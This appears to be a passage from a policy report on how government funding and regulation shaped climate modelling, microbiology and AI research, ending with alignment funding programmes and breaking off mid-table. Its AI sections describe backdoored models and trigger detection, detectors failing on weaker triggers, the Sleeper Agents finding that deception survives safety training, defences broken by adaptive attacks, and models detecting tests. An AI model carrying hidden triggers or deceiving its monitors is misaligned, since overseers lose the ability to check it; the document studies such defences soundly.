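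Congress rejected the administration's proposal to eliminate funding for NOAA's research office, which includes GFDL. In January 2026 the Oregon television station KTVZ reported that lawmakers were about to give the office $634 million, and the spending bill became law that month. The administration then proposed abolishing the office again in its 2027 budget, along with more than $1 billion in cuts across NOAA, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. GFDL has kept its funding so far, but its staff have had to plan for closure two years in a row.

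NCAR has had less protection from Congress, because the administration tried to reorganise it without waiting for a new budget. The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), a group of universities, runs the centre for NSF. In November 2025 the White House budget office told NSF to bring NCAR's mission "more closely" into line with the administration's priorities, Scientific American reported. In December the office's director, Russell Vought, announced that the government would break up the centre, which he called a major source of "climate alarmism". Zhang (2026), in *Inside the White House Plans for NCAR*, used court filings to show what officials were discussing that month:

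| Part of NCAR | What officials proposed |
|---|---|
| Climate laboratory | Act against its climate change research, or move its work to universities |
| Atmospheric chemistry laboratory | Keep it (one email) or act against it (another) |
| Wyoming supercomputing centre | Keep funding it, but under a new operator and with less climate work |
| Two research aircraft | Transfer them, possibly to NOAA |
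| Weather, water forecasting and computing laboratories | Keep them |

The officials' disagreement over atmospheric chemistry shows how much a project's description can matter. One official considered the laboratory useful because it helps predict weather and fires. Another replied that the same research covers greenhouse gases, and that its findings support emissions rules the administration opposes. Modellers could once attract money by presenting similar work as forecasting, defence or energy policy, but now its connection with climate policy could cost them funding.

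UCAR sued in March 2026, alleging that the government was punishing Colorado, where NCAR is based, for a political dispute over a convicted election official. On 1 June Judge Richard Brooke Jackson temporarily blocked the transfer of the supercomputing centre. He found that NSF had probably broken the law by giving no reasons and by deciding before the public comment period ended (Zhang, 2026, *Judge Temporarily Blocks Transfer of NCAR Supercomputer*). He also thought that the dispute with Colorado might have motivated the decision. If it did, a research centre can lose its funder's support for reasons unrelated to its research.

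The order came too late to prevent some of the damage. Eight of the roughly 60 employees who managed the supercomputing centre had left in four months, and several had blamed the uncertainty, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Federal judge blocks Trump administration's first move to break up Boulder-based NCAR* (2026). Another 16 people had left other parts of UCAR. Losing the Alignment Project's expected second round did less harm, because researchers lost a chance to apply for new money rather than the institution they worked for.

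The future of NCAR's climate research remained unsettled after the injunction. In August the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, filed its own suit to stop the government from ending that research and closing NCAR's main laboratory building (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund v. National Science Foundation*, 2026). UCAR was still managing NCAR on 21 October (Merket, *UCAR and NSF NCAR researchers honored by AMS and AGU*, 2026).

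## What did biodefence money and pathogen rules do to microbiology?

In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The US government responded by spending much more on biodefence research, which looks for ways to detect, prevent and treat deliberate outbreaks. It also tightened the rules on who could handle dangerous microbes, and later tried to stop some results from being published and some kinds of experiment from being done.

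### How fast the money grew

Much of the research money went through the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which is part of the NIH. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) gives the institute's own budget. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) adds up spending across 11 departments and agencies. The figures are in millions of dollars:

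| Fiscal year | NIAID biodefence | NIAID other research | All federal agencies, biological weapons defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 1,327 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 4,970 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 5,604 |
| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 7,206 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 9,509 |

NIAID's biodefence budget grew almost fortyfold in four years, and its share of the institute's total budget rose from 2 per cent to 39 per cent. The federal biodefence total is a poor measure of research spending because it also covers vaccine stockpiles, hospital preparations and, in some years, protecting the mail. About $2.5 billion of the 2005 total was for Project BioShield, a fund for buying vaccines and drugs over several years.

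"Biodefence" was also a broad label. NIAID's list of priority pathogens had more than 50 organisms, including influenza, drug-resistant tuberculosis and *Salmonella*. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, counted $78.8 billion for civilian biodefence from 2001 to 2014, including the proposed budget for 2014. About 82 per cent was for programmes that also had other goals.

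### Did the money come out of other research?

In March 2005 *Science* printed *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, which more than 750 microbiologists had signed. In it, Altman, Bassler and colleagues complained to Zerhouni, the NIH's director, that biodefence was drawing money and people away from the rest of microbiology. They counted the grants NIAID had awarded before and after the start of 2001. The second period was eight months shorter than the first, so the last column below compares yearly rates.

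| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change | Change in yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely bioweapons | 33 | 497 | 15-fold rise | 17-fold rise |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

Model microbes are well-understood species that biologists study to learn how microbes work in general. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of the NIH's own scientists joined the criticism soon afterwards.

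NIAID replied that the money was new and meant for biodefence research, so the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would have received it if the NIH had not. NIAID also objected that the letter compared unequal periods, but correcting for this still leaves clear declines. A more serious problem was that the letter counted only grants reviewed by four NIH panels. The number of panels reviewing work on bacterial physiology had grown from 21 to 30, so some of the missing grants may have gone to other panels.

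The budget figures mostly support NIAID's position that biodefence did not take money from its other research. NIAID's spending on research outside biodefence rose by 52 per cent between 2000 and 2005, while the NIH's whole budget outside biodefence rose by 50 per cent. If biodefence had been taking money from NIAID's other research, spending on that research should have grown more slowly than the NIH's.

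Biodefence did take money from other research at least once. Birmingham (2003), in *The growing pains of biodefense*, reported that the White House had told NIAID to pay for a new anthrax vaccine, and that Congress had then removed the money for it. NIAID spread the $233 million bill over two years and took half of the first year's share from outside biodefence by cutting six months off new grants. If the two yearly shares were equal, researchers outside biodefence lost about $58 million, or 2.4 per cent of their 2003 budget. That is a small sum, but it makes NIAID's later statement that biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources" too strong.

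The signatories had a stronger case that biodefence money was changing what microbiologists worked on. Biodefence's share of NIAID's research project grants rose from 3 per cent in 2001 to 18 per cent in 2004. In 2004, 25.9 per cent of biodefence applications succeeded, compared with 23.5 per cent of other applications, which implies that about a quarter of all applications were for biodefence. NIAID did not deny that researchers were moving, but replied that they were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease and that fields always change as new questions come up.

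NIAID's own list of benefits also shows that funding depended heavily on whether a microbe counted as a bioweapon. Between 2000 and 2004 its spending on *Salmonella* rose by 270 per cent and on *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, by 560 per cent. Spending on malaria rose by 40 per cent, and on basic research into the bacteria behind sepsis and hospital infections by 49 per cent, roughly in line with the NIH as a whole. *Shigella* probably started from a low base, and some researchers may have relabelled existing work. But hospital infections were killing an estimated 99,000 Americans a year, so a panel free to spend the new money on any infectious disease would have been unlikely to choose these proportions.

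The two sides used different baselines. NIAID compared its budget with what it would have had if the biodefence money had gone to another department, and by that measure microbiology gained. The signatories compared the research NIAID funded with what microbiologists would have done with the same money and no conditions, although that option was never available.

### What the money bought

NIAID paid for two large high-security laboratories, in Boston and Galveston, and a network of smaller ones. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists at Galveston worked with Pfizer to test whether its vaccine still protected against new variants. The government spent $120 million between 2001 and 2005 to scale up production of a safer type of smallpox vaccine. Smallpox never came back, but a vaccine of this type became the main one used in the 2022 outbreak of mpox, a related disease. A smallpox drug developed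 with biodefence money did not make mpox heal faster in trials.

Some of the money was probably wasted. Ariella Rosengard of the University of Pennsylvania, one of only two US researchers known to have worked on a real smallpox protein before September 2001, told Birmingham that NIAID had turned her down. The reviewers may have had good reasons, but few of them had experience in the field they were judging. Alfred Sommer, the dean of public health at Johns Hopkins, expected most of the newcomers to contribute little and leave, but thought the programme would be worthwhile if a few bright people stayed.

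### Threats that outsiders could not assess

Whether all this was justified depended on how likely a serious attack was, and the government kept much of its evidence secret. Mark Wheelis, a biological weapons expert at the University of California, Davis, thought people had greatly overestimated the risk of a mass-casualty attack. Officials could answer that past statistics reveal little about the risk of rare catastrophes, and that they had seen intelligence he hadn't. *Avoiding the Plague*, from the defence think tank CSBA, concluded that secrecy and poor data made it impossible to say precisely how much more money the country needed, but still suggested an extra $1–5 billion a year.

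Some of the research was also secret. A week before the September 11 attacks, the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA and the Pentagon had been running classified projects to learn what an attacker could do. One was a plan to reproduce a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to test the American vaccine against it. The treaty that bans biological weapons allows defensive work, but outsiders can tell defence from offence only if they know what a laboratory is making and why. While these projects were secret, neither foreign governments nor American academics could tell whether they were defensive.

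The Department of Homeland Security later took on much of this work. Sell and Watson list $120 million from 2011 to 2014 for its programme to assess biological threats, and note that the department could not give them complete budget data. Outsiders could therefore see roughly what the assessments cost, but they could not judge their quality. There was an exception in 2008, when a National Research Council committee examined the methods behind one assessment and advised the department not to base decisions on it until the flaws were corrected. This suggests that even a small outside review can find serious mistakes in secret work.

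The panel that chose which microbes needed the strictest security relied partly on intelligence, so microbiologists whose costs rose as a result could not fully check the reasons.

### Who may handle a dangerous microbe

Select agents are the microbes and toxins that the US government regulates because someone could use them to do severe harm. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, traces the rules to 1995, when a man with ties to a white supremacist group used a false letterhead to order plague bacteria by post. No law stopped him from having them. From 1997, laboratories had to register before sending or receiving a select agent, but not if they only kept one. So when the FBI asked in 2001 for a list of laboratories that held anthrax, the list was probably incomplete.

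Congress closed the gap with two laws, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002. Laboratories now had to register just to possess a select agent, and everyone with access had to pass a government security check. The PATRIOT Act barred several groups, including people convicted of serious crimes, users of illegal drugs and most citizens of countries that the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. By the end of 2012, the government had approved more than 13,000 people at over 400 facilities.

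Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, and only one confirmed loss in 3,412 shipments. This is reassuring, but we can't tell how many thefts the rules prevented, because nobody kept comparable records before. People with some training can also collect many of these microbes from nature. Investigators traced the 2001 spores to a federal laboratory, where the main danger was an employee with authorised access. By paying for more laboratories, the government increased the number of people with that access. In 2010 President Obama ordered stricter security for the most dangerous agents, and the resulting rules included ongoing checks on staff.

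The rules could be hard on people who made mistakes. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept some old anthrax-infected tissue when his professor told him to clear out a freezer. His supervisors said that saving specimens was normal practice, but federal prosecutors charged him under the PATRIOT Act. Even so, 93 per cent of researchers in one survey Morse cites said the government should regulate these agents, though many feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers. In an earlier survey, about 40 per cent said they had spent research money on security upgrades.

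### Fewer papers for each dollar

Beatrice Dias and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the best-known attempt to measure what the laws did to research. In a 2010 paper in *PNAS*, they compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002. As a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the select agent rules do not cover. Morse gives their figures for papers per million dollars of research funding:

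| Microbe | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

Dias and her colleagues concluded that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But papers on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive, so the laws were not the only cause. Dividing by the increase for *Klebsiella* leaves anthrax research about 3.7 times as expensive as before and Ebola research about 1.5 times.

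Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for both microbes rose steeply over the same period, and a field that suddenly gets far more money usually produces fewer papers per dollar for a while, because it first has to train people and build laboratories. Much of the new money was also for developing vaccines and drugs, which requires expensive animal studies and produces fewer papers. Morse, who worked for the agency that enforces the rules, makes a similar point about animal studies. The gap between anthrax and Ebola is another reason to doubt that the rules explain everything, since both microbes came under the same laws. But the rules may have changed less for Ebola researchers, because they already worked in the most secure laboratories.

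Several predicted harms did not appear. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reports no mass exodus of American scientists and no sign that a few powerful institutions had come to control access to the field. The number of papers rose and more institutions took part. New authors entered the field in large numbers, but many soon left, much as Sommer had predicted. Some may have been graduate students who left after finishing their degrees.

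Collaboration with foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in anthrax research. The anthrax decline occurred only in work that did not require live, dangerous bacteria. The select agent rules mostly did not apply to that work, so they can't have caused the decline directly. Researchers may have become wary of anything to do with anthrax, or new biodefence money may have made foreign partners less necessary. Scientists told Dias and her colleagues in interviews that their partnerships had survived but that sending samples abroad had become slow and tedious.

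### The bird flu papers

Neither the money nor the select agent rules directly limited what microbiologists could publish. That changed in 2011, when two teams with NIH funding submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it very rarely spread from person to person. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a version that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

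In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not force them to. Supporters of full publication said that health officials could look for similar changes in wild viruses and get an early warning. Opponents thought surveillance was too patchy for this to help much, and worried that one malicious or careless laboratory could start a pandemic. A released virus can't be recalled, so the harm would be harder to undo than in cryptography, where users can replace a broken cipher.

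The board reversed itself in March 2012, backing Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made it clearer that the viruses were less deadly to ferrets than many people had assumed, and officials gave the board new information about risks and benefits, some of it not public. Nobody had found a workable way to send the missing details only to researchers who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the meeting had been one-sided. Both papers appeared in full by June, and the heads of the NIH and NIAID publicly defended the decision to fund and publish such work, according to Scrip's *US biomedical research chiefs defend 'open' H5N1 data*.

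The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting sensitive technology, much as Meyer had argued about cryptography in 1977. Fouchier applied for an export licence under protest and received it in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement the following year, ruling that the exemption for basic research did not apply because the work had a practical aim. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question, so European scientists still could not be sure when they needed a licence to submit a paper.

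The board's advice, like the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, came after the researchers had their results. For a dangerous virus this was much too late, because withholding a paper does nothing to prevent an accident in the laboratory that already has the virus.

### From checking papers to refusing grants

The US government therefore began to intervene earlier. In March 2012 it told agencies to review the research they funded on 15 dangerous agents for possible misuse. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, it paused funding for experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, though the NIH later exempted 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when the health department introduced a review for proposals that might create a potential pandemic pathogen. The department reviewed only a handful of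 projects under this policy, and did so in private.

A broader policy from 2024 was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to replace the 2024 policy within 120 days. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, which may be harmless. The NIH and other agencies had to suspend or review projects before they had a new policy to apply. They suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Tuberculosis is an odd target for a policy aimed at pandemics, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

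The replacement policy came out in July 2026, more than ten months late. Its main rule bars federal money for work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it spread or resist treatment, according to Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Earlier policies had mostly required a review of such work. A new federal board will assess proposals that may fall under the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new federal life science grants for five years. The policy also restricts work with foreign partners.

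Under the policy described in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), officials now look at the possible consequences of an experiment instead of checking whether the microbe is on a limited list. A list is easy to follow but misses dangers its writers didn't foresee. A rule about consequences can cover those dangers, but scientists have to predict the outcome of an experiment before they run it. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter controls, thought the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

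Alignment researchers would face the same difficulty under a similar rule, because they sometimes train a model to deceive people in order to test whether a monitor can detect the deception.

The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories were so broad that they would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. One of its officers told CIDRAP that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). The policy allows the development of essential medical products. But a scientist who can't tell whether a project is banned has good reason to propose something else, and the dropped project won't appear in any count of rejected grants.

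Agencies had 120 days to publish detailed guidance, and the policy was due to start in mid-November 2026. The 40 suspended projects were to stay suspended in the meantime. For now the ban covers only federally funded work, so a company or philanthropist could still pay for experiments the government won't fund, as private donors did for stem cells. A federal working group is considering how to manage privately funded research, though broad limits on it would need a new law.

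## What did earlier government AI programmes do to research on explanation and robustness?

Between 2017 and about 2024, American defence and intelligence agencies ran three research programmes on explaining and securing AI models. They are the nearest precedent for AI Forge, which covers much the same subjects. Decades earlier, ARPA and AI researchers had disagreed about how practical ARPA-funded work should be.

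### ARPA after 1969

In the 1960s ARPA funded the AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon generously and set them few specific objectives. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, the "direct military purpose" rule that later caused difficulties for ARPA's climate programme. The amendment was short-lived, and the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) suggests that ARPA's own managers could often satisfy it by rewriting project descriptions to emphasise applications.

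Officials kept pressing for practical results after the law was no longer in force. AI funding for the three universities hardly fell, but officials asked for more interim reports and tangible results. Much of DARPA's basic computing research moved to NSF. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical report on AI. American reviewers then raised some of the same questions, and DARPA shifted money out of robotics. Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, denied that Lighthill's report had any effect in the United States.

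According to the National Research Council, US federal funding for AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Most of the money went to applications. The share for basic research fell from 42 to 31 per cent, but spending on it almost doubled.

DARPA learned from its speech research to agree on tests in advance. In 1971 it began a five-year project on understanding continuous speech, at $3 million a year, without settling how to judge the results. A Carnegie Mellon system may have met the targets, but people disagreed about the testing and DARPA cancelled the planned second stage. When it returned to speech in 1984, it settled the tests with researchers beforehand and held annual evaluations with the agency that became NIST. Every group quickly adopted the most successful techniques, which soon reached commercial products. Critics thought the evaluations also narrowed the range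 of methods researchers tried.

### Explaining a model to its user

DARPA's Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the intended user as someone who depends on an AI system's decisions, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to believe an alert that a video shows two trucks loading cargo. DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha thought a summary of a system's inner workings was not enough to make a user understand the system.

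Eleven teams built systems that explained themselves, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory organised the evaluation. The plan was to compare four conditions: a system that explained every decision, the same system with partial explanations, the same system with none, and a standard system that could not explain itself. Researchers would measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed their task better and trusted the system when they should. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, since a user may like an explanation that makes them trust a wrong answer.

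Turek, the programme's second manager, reported in the presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* that about 12,700 people took part in the studies, 10,800 of them without supervision. Users preferred systems that explained themselves. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong. In one study, researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition. They had learned something about the model, but this doesn't mean they made better diagnoses.

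The teams found some evidence against DARPA's assumption that accurate models would be harder to explain. A method from the University of California, Berkeley, checked whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of visual evidence as in training, and used the answer to correct its mistakes. This raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on birds and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. The teams' results were harder to compare because DARPA dropped its plan to test them all on common problems, and the psychologists could not produce a working computational model of explanation. One team reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* that many agents trained by trial and error seemed capable but were too brittle to explain.

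These results come from a period when most work was on image classifiers and agents in simulated worlds. Several teams used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. In 2018 a team at Google found that some of these maps hardly changed when it replaced a model's trained weights with random ones. A map could therefore look convincing while revealing little about what the model had learned. Asking users whether they liked the map would not expose this fault, but testing whether they could predict the model's mistakes might.

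Testing explanations on people was the most distinctive contribution of DARPA's explainable AI programme, but it did not become normal practice. A later study by MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that researchers often don't test explainable AI methods on people. They might have run even fewer of these tests without DARPA, but nobody has measured that.

### Did DARPA change the study of models' inner mechanisms?

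While DARPA's teams were testing explanations on users, a small group of researchers was studying what individual parts of a neural network do. Much of this work took place at companies. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI showed how a neuron that detected cars combined signals from neurons that detected windows, wheels and car bodies. Some of the group left to help found Anthropic in 2021 and turned to language models. In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit, traced how a small language model chooses the right name to finish a sentence. These researchers wanted an account of the mechanism that they could test by changing the model, whether or not an analyst or a pilot would find it helpful.

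DARPA can't have started this line of research, because Google researchers were already publishing pictures of what neurons respond to in 2015, a year before DARPA asked for proposals. The programme also wasn't aimed at the dangers that worried alignment researchers. When it ended, its managers thought an AI catastrophe had become a distant curiosity. The success of deep learning would have made more people want explanations even without DARPA, so the growth in papers on the subject is poor evidence of the programme's influence.

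There was one clear connection. In April 2017, a month before DARPA's programme began, David Bau and colleagues at MIT published network dissection, which matches neurons to concepts by comparing where each neuron is active in an image with the image's labelled parts. The programme then supported an extension to models that generate images. The researchers could, for instance, remove trees from a generated scene by switching off the neurons associated with trees. Bau went on to study language models and now leads an NSF-funded project that gives researchers access to the internal activity of large open models. DARPA helped an academic group that stayed in the field, but the group had published its first method without the programme and also had money from NSF and IBM, so it might well have continued anyway.

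The programme mostly missed the study of inner mechanisms. It doesn't seem to have drawn many people away from that work either, since the companies and nonprofits were paying their own staff.

### TrojAI and the search for hidden backdoors

IARPA's TrojAI programme had a narrower aim, which was to detect trojans. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. For example, an attacker might train a traffic-sign classifier to work perfectly except when a stop sign has a certain sticker on it, which makes the classifier read the sign as a speed limit. Ordinary tests will miss the trojan unless they happen to include the trigger, in this case the sticker.

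IARPA started research on detecting sabotaged AI models in 2020 with four teams. Evaluators led by NIST built sets of clean and sabotaged models, and the teams wrote programs to tell them apart. IARPA had the results posted on a public leaderboard, which outside researchers could also enter. DARPA had used the same method for speech recognition.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main ways of finding a trojan. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast, but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour, and was arguably the more successful method. A method called Neural Cleanse had already used the same basic idea on image classifiers in 2019. TrojAI's teams extended it to other kinds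 of model and tested it much more thoroughly.

The leaderboard also encouraged teams to tune their detectors to each round. In one round on large language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean and sabotaged models perfectly. When the evaluators then tried them on 12 sabotaged models whose triggers worked less reliably, performance varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly the level of guessing. An earlier round on question-answering models showed only a small drop, so good scores did not always depend on the details of the test. But someone choosing a detector from the leaderboard would not have known whether its score depended on them.

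Reese and colleagues also report that nobody could remove a trojan and be certain that the model was clean. Some models that nobody had sabotaged had "natural" trojans, such as an association between cows and grass, which an attacker could exploit in much the same way. Meta's decision about what to release also shaped the government's research agenda, because the teams could not properly study large language models until the company released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. The programme did not cover models above about seven billion parameters.

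IARPA's TrojAI programme produced public datasets, detectors and many papers. The wider growth of research on backdoors is harder to credit to it, because several of the founding papers came out before 2020 and the spread of language models gave researchers new systems to attack. According to AFCEA's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, the programme's manager claimed that impact before the work had finished. The final report is more modest and says that IARPA had hoped to involve more outside researchers.

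### What TrojAI took from interpretability

Late in the programme, TrojAI's evaluators borrowed methods from interpretability. They first tried sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a short list of active features from a much longer dictionary. Anthropic and independent researchers had made the method popular in 2023. The evaluators compared a clean model with one containing a trojan triggered by the word "playfully". If the method had found a feature for the trojan, the trigger should have changed the list of active features more in the trojaned model than in the clean one. This happened in some layers, but it also happened when the evaluators compared harmless inputs. The test was inconclusive and covered only two models.

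They had more success with linear probes. A probe represents the model's internal activity on one input as a list of numbers, *x*. The evaluators averaged these lists over inputs that set off the trojan, and again over inputs that did not:

*w* = average *x* (trojan active) − average *x* (trojan inactive)

score = *w* · *x*

A higher score means the activity looks more like that of an active trojan. Across the trojans in 40 models, the probes from the best layers averaged 0.935 on an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They did better when the attacker had trained the model to give its planted response immediately after the trigger (0.998) than when the response could come at any later point (0.865). This is a good result for such a simple method, but the evaluators needed examples of the trigger to train each probe, which a defender who had just downloaded a suspicious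 model would not have.

Researchers outside the programme had already used similar probes to detect harmful behaviour in language models, and Reese and colleagues cite that work as their starting point. The report also discusses Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers planted backdoors in models and found that safety training often failed to remove deceptive behaviour from the larger ones. By then the companies were supplying ideas to the government programme, although IARPA had begun working on backdoors years earlier.

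TrojAI also contributed to research on explanation. Its evaluators came second in a 2024 interpretability competition with a method that reconstructs a trigger as a recognisable picture. People had to identify the original trigger from eight options. They recognised a clownfish 92 per cent of the time but an elephant-skin texture only 5 per cent, which is worse than guessing. The Explainable AI programme had also worked with TrojAI. Turek reports that a person using a tool from Carnegie Mellon could find sabotaged classifiers better than the automated systems of September 2020. The same project showed that people other than the original attacker could exploit a sabotaged model, because they did not need the exact trigger.

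### GARD and the NSF's safe learning programme

DARPA's GARD programme dealt with attacks on models that nobody had sabotaged. When DARPA (2019) announced it, the standard example was an altered stop sign that a person could still read easily but a self-driving car mistook for a 45 mph sign. Most defences worked only against the attacks their designers had built them for, and DARPA wanted defences that worked against a wider range.

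GARD's clearest products were shared tools. One was Armory, a public testbed where researchers could test a defence against many attacks under varying conditions. It relied on a software library called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. According to DARPA (2021), the library began outside the programme and GARD was helping to develop it. MeriTalk reported that GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, pointed to cryptography as a field that had improved by letting people attack its methods openly. Some of the programme's algorithms came from work with Google researchers, according to ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024). DARPA released tools to the public and gave them to the Pentagon's AI office, which could adapt them for military use.

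Matt Turek, by then a senior DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses". That may have been true for the attacks it studied, but the broader problem remained unsolved. In 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind broke 12 recent defences for language models by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90 per cent against most of them. GARD's open tools were meant to encourage this kind of testing, so they have probably remained more useful than its defences.

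The NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme was closer to alignment researchers' interests. NSF launched it in 2023 with money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and announced $10.9 million of awards that October. NSF asked for research on systems that would stay safe in unfamiliar situations. It also invited work on inspecting a model's internal logic to find faults that ordinary testing would miss. That work is much closer to what Olah's group was doing than to DARPA's explanations for analysts.

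This shows that a civilian science agency could fund such research without a military purpose. But Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for years before NSF joined it, and because it supplied part of the money, we cannot know whether NSF would have chosen the same questions alone.

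## What do government programmes ask alignment researchers to study, and what do they leave out?

Researchers who wanted government money for alignment or control work in 2025 and 2026 had three main options: AISI's Alignment Project, the Safeguarded AI programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF were setting up. The organisers chose their problems in very different ways, and they sometimes use the same word to mean different things.

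### Who chose the questions

AISI's researchers and their collaborators wrote the Alignment Project's agenda. They divided its two challenges, control and alignment, into questions for each discipline, running roughly from pure theory to experiments, so that an economist or a cognitive scientist could start from a familiar problem. Applicants could also propose something that wasn't on the list.

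The Alignment Project said at its launch that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community underrated, but many of its alignment questions concerned scalable oversight, which means helping people check work that they couldn't judge unaided. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. AISI said that the list went into more detail on areas its own teams had worked on, and that the extra detail didn't mean those areas were more important. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had co-written the 2018 paper that proposed debate. This emphasis therefore seems to have come from scientists who had joined the government, not from ministers.

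UK AISI made 60 awards from more than 800 applications. It first judged every proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability. Staff then helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans, including their "theory of change", an account of how the research would make AI safer. This help was probably useful, but it also let AISI move proposals towards its own thinking before the expert reviewers saw them.

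The winners still work on a wide range of problems. Ben Van Roy of Stanford is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. A team at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen is studying how models detect that they are being tested (ELLIS Institute, 2026). LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible, which should give it less reason to deceive.

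Bengio also advises the fund, as does Shafi Goldwasser, who helped define secure encryption in the 1980s. UK AISI quotes Goldwasser and another adviser supporting methods with provable guarantees. Rogaway argued that a similar preference for proofs led cryptographers to neglect privacy, and a fund that starts from theory could develop the same blind spot.

UK AISI said the promised second funding round was unlikely to happen in 2026, so anyone who had spent the spring preparing a proposal based on the agenda had to find another funder.

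The people who expect to use AI Forge's results had much more say in choosing its questions. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. DARPA's *AI Forge* describes the resulting 15 challenges as a consensus. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which had called for the programme in July 2025. *AI Forge* mentions no university researchers at the workshop, although universities will lead all the projects. Of the 13 government sponsors that GovSignals lists, only NSF and CAISI are civilian bodies.

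| Interpretability | Control | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Find the internal causes of a model's behaviour | Build models that recognise uncertainty and ask for help | Withstand poisoned training data |
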